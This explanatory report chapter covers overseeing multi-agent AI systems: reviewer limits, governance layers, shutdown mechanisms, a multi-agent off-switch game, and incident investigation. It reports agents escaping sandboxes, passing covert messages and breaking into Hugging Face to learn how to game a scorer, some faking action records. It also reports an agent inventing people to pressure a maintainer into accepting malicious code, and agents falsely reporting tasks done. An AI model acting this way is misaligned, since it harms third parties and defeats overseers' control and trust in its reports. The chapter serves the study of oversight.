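6. **Set the limits first.** Before seeing the results, the operator and the ministry should agree on what increase in an unwanted ability would delay the change. For the hospital network, they might postpone an upgrade if the connected agents identify more than one patient in a thousand.

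## Arranging oversight and a way to stop the system

Tests run before a change won't catch every problem, so someone also has to watch the system while it runs and be able to stop it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for Australia's industry department in August 2026.

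An overseer has to see what the agents do, understand it, decide whether to intervene, and do so early enough to help. One person can often do all this for a single model using one log and one switch. When no component has information about the whole system, an overseer can have a record of every message and still not understand what the group's actions will lead to.

### Where oversight breaks down

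Reid and colleagues list conditions that make a group hard to oversee. One is that each agent holds only part of the information about what has happened so far and why. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 hospitals start prescribing the same drug for pneumonia. Each agent's log shows that it read some reports and made a sensible suggestion, but no single log contains the reason the drug spread. To find it, an overseer would have to combine the logs and trace which reports influenced which agents.

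Software can draw this network of influence, and a fixed, readable format for messages makes it easier to follow. Reid and colleagues also suggest checking whether such aids work. Researchers could give reviewers some finished cases, ask them to reconstruct what happened and where somebody could have intervened, and record how often they are right and how long they take. Agents' written reasoning helps too, although it doesn't always match what a model goes on to do. It may also be getting harder to read. Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model discusses a tendency towards illegible reasoning after training for performance.

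Unclear delegation makes it hard for an overseer to decide whether to step in, because they can't tell which agents have permission for what they are doing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its buying agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent last checked its limit when negotiations began several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking an agent's authority before every consequential action. An agent that takes over part of a task should also get only the permissions that part requires.

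The network also handles cases faster than a small team can review them. At 200 patients per hospital, it handles 200,000 cases a month. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 33,000 hours, or the full-time work of some 220 people. If the ministry had ten reviewers and every case needed their approval, each reviewer would have about 27 seconds per case. People in this position tend to trust the machine, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge the work.

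Reid and colleagues would cap the number of cases per reviewer, slow the system when reviewers reach the cap, and send them only actions that are risky, irreversible or unusual. If the hospital agents decide which cases are risky, they may fail to flag the ones they misjudge, so the ministry should reserve some of its reviewers' time for cases chosen at random. It can also plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

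Speed is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because an operator with enough money can hire more reviewers or run the system more slowly. The split state is harder to deal with, because two hundred reviewers who each read one hospital's cases could all miss a pattern that exists only across hospitals.

### Proposals for governing a group

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection, so that one layer can stop a failure that another misses. The outermost is regulation, including liability, insurance and limits on how much power one group of agents can gather. Inside it, certified human overseers watch the system with automated tools and have the authority to intervene. Before taking part, each agent must also meet baseline standards, such as resisting manipulation and responding to a shutdown command.

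The remaining layer is the design of the market where the agents trade. Agents would work inside a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside, and each would have an identity tied to a legal owner. An agent that harms others would pay for the harm. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeats what is already there, because repetition makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone.

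Such a fee might discourage the short, popular reports that crowded out useful ones in the hospital network. It might also discourage hospitals from confirming each other's results, although a confirmation adds evidence even when it repeats the text of an earlier report. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each application would need its own way of estimating the value of information.

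The layers protect well only if they miss failures for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of failures. If the misses are unrelated, one failure in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 2% of failures are of a kind that every layer misses, at least 200 times as many get through.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) take up the same agenda but focus on incentives. They doubt that training alone can guarantee good behaviour, since a capable agent might pass its checks and still pursue other aims later. Their "governance graph" formally describes who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how overseers record and review evidence. People and AI agents enforce the rules while the system runs, using rewards and sanctions that should make compliance the best choice even for an agent with bad values.

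If breaking a rule gains an agent *g*, and overseers catch a share *q* of violations, the penalty must exceed *g*/*q* to deter it. At a detection rate of 10%, that is more than ten times the gain. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a program. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are temporary and that the threat of dismissal or liability doesn't apply to them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they misbehave. Losing the bond would serve as the penalty, but a bond of ten times the possible gain might keep small hospitals from taking part.

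Sanctions also do nothing about harm that breaks no rule, such as the delay that Pigou's drivers caused one another.

Separation of duties is a simpler arrangement, which Reid and colleagues borrow from human organisations. Whoever starts a consequential action can't also approve it. In the hospital network, the vendor could propose a new weighting formula but would need the ministry's approval to install it. The approver must be able to refuse and have a reason to look closely. Otherwise approval is a formality, as it was in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where software reviewers approved harmful code.

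Builders can also have some agents supervise others. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes supervisors that sit between the human operators and the working agents, evaluate the agents' output, flag anomalies and suspend the work if something crosses a threshold. Unlike human reviewers, these supervisors can keep up with the agents. But they may share the biases of the agents they watch, and if several supervisors adjust to one another's judgements, they can fail together.

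All four arrangements are open to that objection wherever they use AI to do the checking:

| Arrangement | Who would run it | Evidence so far | Where shared blind spots could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | A market operator, certified overseers, insurers and governments | A proposal without experiments | AI judges that decide whether finished work met its contract |
| Governance graph | Whoever writes the rules, with people and AI agents as enforcers | A theory, which a companion paper applies to collusion in a simulated market | AI enforcers that gather and review evidence |
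| Separation of duties | The organisations that deploy the agents | Long use among people | A proposer and an approver that run on the same model |
| Supervising agents | The system's builder | In use already, but the analysis of their limits is conceptual | Every judgement the supervisors make |

Using a different model to do the checking is only a partial remedy, as Kohli's panel of judges showed. Bisconti and colleagues ask for different sources of evidence and separate lines of authority as well as more supervisors. A supervisor that reasons in the same way as a hospital agent will often find the agent's explanation convincing. A supervisor that compares the agent's suggestions with laboratory results and the national register of deaths is more likely to notice a mistake, even if it runs on the same model as the agent.

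The vendor should test a supervisor on errors that the agents actually made and that people discovered by other means. A tester who invents errors is likely to choose ones that somebody already knows to look for. Even a test on real errors will overstate how well the supervisor detects them, because it leaves out the errors that nobody has found.

Strong oversight also brings back some of the centralisation that these systems lack. A market operator who admits agents, sets fees and halts trading has a great deal of power over the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these controls and disable them or turn them against others. They want several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene, which reduces the danger but makes quick decisions harder.

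### Can results do the overseeing?

A vendor might reply that the hospital network needs none of this. The weighting formula already covers all 200,000 patients every month, and extending it to another thousand hospitals costs almost nothing. If an agent reasons badly in a way that no reviewer would spot, the problem may still show up in its patients' readmissions.

Human reviewers can't match this advantage. But the formula compares hospitals only on the measure it uses, and its results can't show that the measure is wrong.

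Suppose a new pneumonia drug keeps patients out of hospital but makes sudden deaths at home more likely. Of every 1,000 patients on the old drug, 150 return within 30 days and 20 die at home. On the new one, 120 return and 40 die at home. If all of a hospital's patients followed this pattern, its reports would carry 25% more weight after it switched drugs, which would lead more agents to recommend the new drug. If 10,000 patients a month eventually took it, 300 fewer would return to hospital and 200 more would die each month. The ministry would see readmissions fall from 15% to 12% and conclude that the network was working, and more readmission data would strengthen that conclusion.

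A much smaller check could reveal the problem. Following about 1,140 similar patients on each drug and counting deaths wherever they occur would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But feedback can't supply the idea of counting those deaths, so somebody overseeing the system has to think of it.

Adding deaths at home to the formula would improve it, but the ministry could no longer use them as an independent check. It would need another measure that doesn't affect a hospital's weight. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the scores from safety monitors out of any reward that agents receive, because agents may otherwise adapt to satisfy the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues would also keep the exact triggers for an investigation secret and change them over time, as financial auditors do. The drawback in a public health service is that hospitals can't challenge a measure they don't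 know about.

Feedback also arrives late. It takes 30 days to find out whether a patient came back, and the weights then don't change until the next monthly update. Feedback works best as oversight where results arrive quickly, mistakes are easy to reverse, and the measure is close to what people want. In a bread market, feedback about stale loaves meets these conditions, but feedback about flour containing something that makes people ill ten years later does not.

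### Who answers for the outcome

An overseer who finds the extra deaths will want to know who is responsible. Reid and colleagues give three reasons this can be hard to establish: the record may be incomplete, the record may be complete but the decisive step hard to find, or there may be no decisive step. Better logs help with the first problem, and better tools for searching them help with the second. Neither helps with the third, as when 400 hospitals each sent an accurate report about readmissions and the drug spread because of the reports' combined effect.

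For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to roles before anything goes wrong. The hospitals could answer for their doctors' decisions, the vendor for the model and the software, and the ministry for choosing readmissions as the measure. The ministry would then have to answer for the deaths at home even though it prescribed nothing. Assigning responsibility in advance also gives each party a reason to check its own part, which a general promise to investigate later does not.

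Formal responsibility requires an identifiable person or organisation behind each agent. If several hospitals' agents share one login, nobody can tell whose agent acted, even from a perfect log. Tomašev and colleagues would refuse entry to any agent without a verified owner, including agents that other agents create.

A court could take a company's assets to compensate the people it harmed, but a loose network may lack common assets to take. The bonds and insurance that Tomašev and colleagues propose would provide some money for compensation. Insurers could also charge more for riskier agents, but they may struggle to set the price, because insurance is cheapest when losses are unrelated and a thousand copies of one model can all cause losses in the same week.

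### Stopping a thousand agents

Switching off one agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has passed to others. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass on a shutdown command to every agent working under it, and that agents have a time limit in case the command never arrives. Tomašev and colleagues also want the system to track every process an agent has started or delegated.

Without an orchestrator, there is no obvious place to send a stop command, so time limits matter more. The ministry could issue each hospital agent a permit that expires after an hour unless somebody renews it. An agent that loses contact would then stop by default. However, a fault in the permit server would stop the agents at all thousand hospitals within the hour.

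A complete stop is also rarely the best first response. Tomašev and colleagues propose *circuit breakers*, automatic rules that begin with mild measures, such as limiting how often agents can contact each other, and end by pausing everything non-essential. The hospital network could first stop exchanging reports and let each agent keep working with its own hospital's records. If that weren't enough, the vendor could restore the weights from before the trouble started, and switch the agents off only if that failed too. Somebody should decide in advance what evidence would justify switching them on again.

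How quickly overseers must act depends on how fast errors spread. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring the time an error takes to reach half the agents. If the number of hospitals following a bad report starts at one and doubles every day, it passes 500 after nine days, and a committee that meets weekly gets one chance to stop the spread before then. If the number doubles every hour, the error reaches half the network overnight, and only an automatic rule can stop it in time.

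Automatic rules produce false alarms. A circuit breaker that checks the network every hour and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks will interrupt the network needlessly about every six weeks. Operators who get tired of this may raise the threshold until the breaker no longer works.

Doctors also need to be able to work without the network. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a share of decisions for people, partly so that they don't lose their skills. A hospital could have its doctors treat some patients without the agent every week and occasionally practise a whole afternoon without it. The ministry can't really stop the network if nobody dares to switch it off because the doctors can no longer cope without it.

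The hospital network is an easy case because the vendor's servers run every agent. Where several companies run agents under shared rules, each can stop only its own, so their agreement has to specify who can order a halt to all the agents. On the open internet, nobody has that authority. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that it's unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone else's business.

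### When agents stop waiting for permission

A switch is most useful if agents leave people time to use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this for a single agent, which can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The action has a value *x* for both the agent and the human, but only the human knows *x*. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when such an agent waits. Suppose it believes that *x* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The human sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability exp(*x*/β) / [exp(*x*/β) + 1]. If β is close to 0, the human almost never errs, and if β is very large, the human might as well toss a coin. The agent then prefers waiting, or is indifferent, exactly when:

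|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.4 waits, one that expects 0.6 acts without asking, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. If the agent learns more and σ falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.125. An agent therefore has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain of what people want. It also has less reason to ask if it considers its overseer careless.

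The proof starts with a positive μ. The advantage of waiting over acting is then the average of −*x* / [exp(*x*/β) + 1], because the agent loses *x* whenever the human refuses. This expression equals −exp(−*x*/2β) times *x* / [exp(*x*/2β) + exp(−*x*/2β)]. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(−*x*/2β) gives, up to a constant factor, a normal distribution whose mean is lower by σ²/2β. The remaining fraction takes opposite values at *x* and −*x*, so its average is zero exactly when the new mean is zero, which happens at μ = σ²/2β. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a negative μ.

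#### From one agent to two

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. They call a group corrigible if all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no equilibrium includes an agent that would rather not wait. If the values of the agents' actions are additive, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, whatever its size.

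Even a small interaction between the actions can change this. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, so it acts too. In general, the single-agent condition should be applied to an agent's marginal contribution, which is the value when both act minus the value when only the other does. The difference reward uses the same subtraction.

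In the paper's main example, two agents run advertising campaigns under one marketing manager, and the campaigns share a budget if both run. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If there were only one agent, it would wait for the manager, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. With two agents, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, because if one waits, the manager could run only the other's campaign. Their expected results are then −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

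#### Two nations and a cyber threat

In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once, wait for its government, or switch itself off. The table lists the first nation's payoff, then the second's.

| First nation | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
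| Waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If either system is off, the other prefers waiting (a payoff of 5) to acting (4), so each is individually corrigible. When both are on, it is an equilibrium for both to wait, and this is the best result for everybody. But it is also an equilibrium for both to act, because a system that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3.

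The choice therefore depends on what each system expects of the other. Leave aside the option of switching off, and let *p* be the probability that the other system waits. Waiting is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*, and acting is worth 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. Waiting is better when:

2 + 4*p* > 3 + *p*, or *p* > 1/3

With these payoffs, a system should wait even if it thinks the other is equally likely to wait or act. Waiting may be harder to justify in larger groups. Suppose the payoffs are the same, agents choose independently, and waiting brings a benefit only if every other agent also waits. An agent should then wait only if the chance that all the others wait exceeds a third. With ten others, each would have to wait with a probability of about 90%, and with 999 others, about 99.9%. Copies of one model would probably make the same choice, which would help in this case.

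The game proves that willingness to wait doesn't always carry over from single agents to a group, even when no agent is malicious or wants to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Agrawal and colleagues chose the nations' payoffs as an illustration, outside their formal framework, and in both examples the agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. The theory also doesn't establish that language models weigh their options this way.

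#### What assurances would change

A credible assurance could help the two nations. If the first is confident that the second will wait, it does best to wait too, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that both believe in. But a bare promise may not create that belief, because a system that intends to act would make the same promise. It also gains if the other waits, getting 4 instead of 3. Inspections or shared logs would be more convincing, and they needn't be perfect, since they only have to raise *p* above a third.

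Assurances wouldn't be enough for the advertising agents, because the first does slightly better by acting even if the second is certain to wait (0.41 against 0.39). The firm would have to change the payoffs. A bonus of a little over 0.07 for waiting would make both agents waiting the only equilibrium. But agents that get a bonus for asking may ask about everything, which could again leave the reviewer with only 27 seconds per case.

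The nations could also change their payoffs. A penalty of *t* for acting without approval lowers the threshold from 1/3 to (1 − *t*)/3, and a penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice whatever the other nation does. Alternatively, they could raise the payoff for waiting. If faster government decisions raised it from 2 to 2.5 when the other nation acts, the threshold would fall to 1/5.

The hospital agents only advise doctors, so in the game's terms they always wait. This could change if the vendor let them order medicines. In a shortage, an agent that asked a pharmacist first might find that other hospitals' agents had already taken the stock, so each agent would have a reason to order before anyone could object. The ministry could hold all orders for a day and then divide the stock by need, so that a hospital would lose nothing by asking first. It could instead give each hospital a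 fixed quota, but this might leave some of the drug where nobody needs it. With quotas, one hospital's order would hardly affect the value of another's, which is close to the case where agents that would wait on their own also wait in a group.

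## Learning from incidents

When many agents do the same harmful thing, they may have influenced one another, or they may all have learned the tendency in training. Closing the channels between agents helps if they influenced one another, but it doesn't remove a tendency they learned in training.

A report on a single incident is good evidence that something can happen, and it often shows how it happened. It can't show how often it happens, because people seldom report uneventful runs. It also rarely establishes that the group caused the harm, since investigators usually have no record of the same agents working alone.

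### Four questions for an investigator

1. What did each agent do?
2. What passed between the agents, including files and accounts that one left where another could find them?
3. Would one agent alone have done the same, given the same task and budget?
4. Does a shared cause, such as the training, the prompt or the environment, explain the pattern better than influence among the agents?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also wants investigators to ask what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

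Shared causes and influence tend to leave different traces:

| Evidence | If the cause is shared | If agents influenced one another |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that had no contact with the rest | They misbehave about as often | They misbehave less often |
| Timing | Each agent starts when it meets the obstacle | Agents start soon after reading a particular message |
| Method | Agents find their own versions | Agents copy details, including mistakes, from a message |
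| Closing the channel | Little changes | The behaviour fades |

Agents that had no contact with the others are the most informative, provided they didn't choose to avoid it. An operator can ensure this by isolating some agents at random in advance. Suppose the health ministry had picked 50 hospitals at random when the hospital network started and cut them off from all other hospitals' reports. Suppose also that a year later, the agents at 300 of the 950 connected hospitals and 4 of the 50 isolated ones recommended a drug combination that turned out to be dangerous.

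The isolated agents have the same model and instruction as the others, so their rate of 8% estimates how often these shared causes produce the mistake without any contact. At that rate, 76 of the 300 connected agents that made the mistake would have made it anyway, and contact accounts for the other 224. These figures are rough, because 4 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%, which puts the number due to contact between about 120 and 280. Without the isolated agents, the ministry could not have made even this rough estimate.

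### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve secret data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from each other and from the internet. Many of them found each other anyway through a shared repository from which they installed software, and they used the repository as a message board. Some got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

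The most detailed account of the agents' exchanges is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things.

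The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret data without using the flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check their records and reject any answer obtained that way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how this scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so METR thinks the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Agents on the board passed on to newcomers the mistaken belief that their records would be checked.

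#### What the agents had in common

No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198, so the agents there were mostly ones that had got stuck. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents had also tried similar things without a message board. On 8 May, during training, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get out through the same repository, before any agent had left a message there. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) reported that researchers had given the agents tasks that should have been impossible. OpenAI later said that it hadn't intended this and that the task depended on links the agent couldn't open.

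OpenAI cleared the earlier message board on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. Within about 20 hours, agents were leaving messages again. They can't have learned this from the erased board during the test, so here too the habit probably came from training. The research model had trained while an earlier board was in use.

OpenAI attributes the habit to training, in which its models learn to split up work and exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and this sometimes earned them a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks agents defer to one another because of subagent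 training, in which a model learns to work under an orchestrator.

That would be an uncomfortable finding for builders, because subagents are useful largely because they defer. But it is OpenAI's interpretation of its own records, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

#### What contact added

On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another posted a working copy of the method to the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then climbed rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, so new arrivals can't account for the rise. The information on the board had changed that morning, but nobody had changed these agents' training or tasks, so shared causes like these don't explain the timing very well.

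Agents also took risks for each other that would make no sense for an agent working alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test, because the results might help other agents. One agent promised to do this, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent, which had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," appears to have given in, although METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

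This is probably the clearest evidence of influence in the incident, since a message reversed the decision the agent was leaning towards. Volunteering was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the agents that did so often believed the scorer would fail them anyway or had little budget left.

Most agents had reasons of their own for joining the attack. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the others. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. One agent cited both its own task and what its peers were doing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

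My best guess at a division would be a poor substitute for an experiment, but the evidence fits a fairly simple account.

 Training and unsolvable tasks made the agents willing to cheat, and contact with other agents determined what they attacked and how far they got.

Some agents on the board became leaders, although nobody appointed them. One agent with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. An auditor who looked for an orchestrator before the tests began would not have found one. Other agents led the attack itself.

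Agents in the group occasionally restrained one another. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But no agent tried to alert a human to what was happening, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

#### What the safeguards did

OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most its models could do. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems and used models with reduced refusals. Its general security monitoring was still running, however, and OpenAI lists alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. After the June alert, staff traced the activity to agents using the repository as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. One of the July alerts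 followed an outage, which Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) attributes to agents overloading the repository.

People had seen the message board two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise what it meant. Reid and colleagues describe this problem of understanding a group's activity.

OpenAI has since found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with the same instructions and software as its customers' agents. This suggests that the test's set-up mattered a great deal. The experiment changed the set-up but not the message board, so it doesn't separate the group's contribution from that of the individual agents.

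#### What remains uncertain

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's data cover only those that used the board. Agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board would be the natural comparison group, but an imperfect one, because the agents that found it were often already looking for ways to cheat. A better test would be to give new agents the same tasks and budgets and hide the other agents' activity from half of them. METR couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

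It is also unclear how much the cooperation achieved. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even in a long run. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of their joint work may have been a distraction.

The records have weaknesses too. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the record of some of their actions, apparently as small tests.

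OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, so at least the messages from peers were fairly common.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

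Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so this behaviour doesn't require a group. One agent did try to work with others, leaving public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, that offered to collaborate on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI hadn't given the agents a way to communicate with each other, but agents with internet access can do so through any public website they can post to.

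Several causes were shared across runs. In some, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had also turned off the filters against cyber misuse and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the internet access was deliberate, unlike in three earlier incidents when Claude models got online because of a configuration error.

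The contact between runs makes the numbers harder to interpret. Of the ten runs, one used GPT-5.6 Sol and nine used Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in all, so its rate was 21%. The usual margin of error for that rate assumes that the runs are independent. If some agents went out of bounds only because they found another agent's accounts, the count includes one agent's behaviour several times. AISI could measure this effect by replaying each later run from just before the agent found the accounts, once with them and once without.

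Reviewing transcripts of past tests is a better way to find out how common such behaviour is. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts. Even a complete count would apply only to tests like these, whereas agents in ordinary use normally have their safeguards on.

### Agents that work among people

Agents in ordinary use interact with their owners and with strangers, so an investigator also has to consider whether a person told the agent to do what it did.

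In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with their own email accounts, lasting memory and access to chat servers, and gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, leaked sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to each other.

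People started most of the agents' actions. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It reset its whole local email set-up instead, after she had approved the idea twice, and lost access to its mail. No other agent was involved, so the answer to the third question in this case is that one agent and one persistent person were enough.

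In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Investigators should therefore check the mailbox or the server to find out what each agent did, rather than rely on its report.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, and one example is enough for that. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures occur. The study also provides little evidence about groups in general. Four agents running on Kimi K2.5 shared one server, and the other two, running on Claude Opus 4.6, shared another. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups could be due to the model, the group size or the people who talked to the agents.

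The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale at Moltbook, a social network that only AI agents may join. Within weeks of its launch, it had 2.6 million registered agents. When agents there seem to form a movement or agree on a plan, researchers have to work out how much of that behaviour came from the agents' owners. The number of registrations doesn't help, because one person can register many agents.

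The six laboratory agents very rarely acted on their own initiative, and kept asking their owners for instructions even after being told to act independently. If agents on Moltbook are similar, people may be directing much of the behaviour that looks spontaneous.

Posting times offer a partial test of whether an agent acted without being prompted. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. An agent that acts only at these moments will post at fairly regular intervals, so posts at odd times suggest that somebody prompted it. Scheduled tasks can also produce posts at other times, so a single odd one is weak evidence. A post that arrives on schedule may still repeat what the owner wrote in the agent's standing instructions, which posting times would not reveal.

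## Judging what is claimed for such a system

Anyone who has to buy, regulate or study a distributed system will meet claims that go far beyond what incidents and laboratory tests can support. Some come from people selling the system and others from people warning against it. The same six steps work for both:

1. Restate the claim as a prediction that somebody could measure.
2. Name the baseline, meaning what the system is supposed to be better or worse than.
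3. Check whether the description contradicts itself.
4. Find the assumptions behind any theorem it cites.
5. Ask what result would refute it.
6. Look for tests by people who don't gain from the answer.

Most of this needs only the published documents and a calculator.

Quadratic Intelligence Swarm (QIS) is a good worked example because its supporters have published a lot about it. Christopher Thomas Trevethan, who holds 39 provisional patents on the design, dates its discovery to June 2025. Most of the publicity comes from a blogger called Rory, whose *QIS Protocol FAQ* describes Rory as an AI agent and not the inventor. The main statement for safety researchers is Rory's *The Alignment Problem Has an Architectural Assumption. QIS Breaks It*, which argues that the field has assumed a central optimiser and that QIS has none.

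In QIS, each agent analyses its own data, condenses what it finds into an "outcome packet" of about 512 bytes, and labels the packet with a fingerprint of the problem. A distributed hash table, a directory spread over many computers, carries the packet to agents with similar problems. They combine the packets they receive and send out new ones. This is close to the invented hospital network, and medicine is also the main example in the QIS documents.

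### What 499,500 pairs are worth

The main claim is that 1,000 agents can form 499,500 "synthesis pairs", and a million agents about 500 billion, while the work needed to route a packet grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

The count is correct, since any *N* things form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 agents. But it is only the number of possible exchanges between pairs, and it would be the same if none of the agents could do anything useful.

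Trevethan, the inventor, makes more careful claims in the specification, *QIS Protocol*, than appear in the publicity. Trevethan calls the pair count a theoretical maximum and estimates that only 0.1–2% of pairs are relevant in a general health network, because a cancer patient learns little from a diabetes patient. With 1,000 agents, each would have between 1 and 20 relevant partners.

Even relevant pairs are not separate pieces of evidence, although Rory describes them that way in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Consensus*. Suppose three hospitals report success rates of 60%, 65% and 72%. If the second beat the first by 5 points and the third beat the second by 7, the third must have beaten the first by 12, so comparing that last pair adds nothing. Likewise, a thousand hospitals supply only a thousand sets of results, however many pairs they form. Doubling the number of hospitals roughly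 quadruples the pairs but, if the hospitals' errors are independent, shrinks the error of the average by only about 29%. If the agents share a model, the effective number of independent opinions may hardly grow.

The cost figure has a similar problem, because it covers delivering a packet but not reading it. To use every pair, each agent has to read a packet from every other agent.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Steps to route one packet | Packets each agent reads to use every pair |
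|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 20 | 999,999 |

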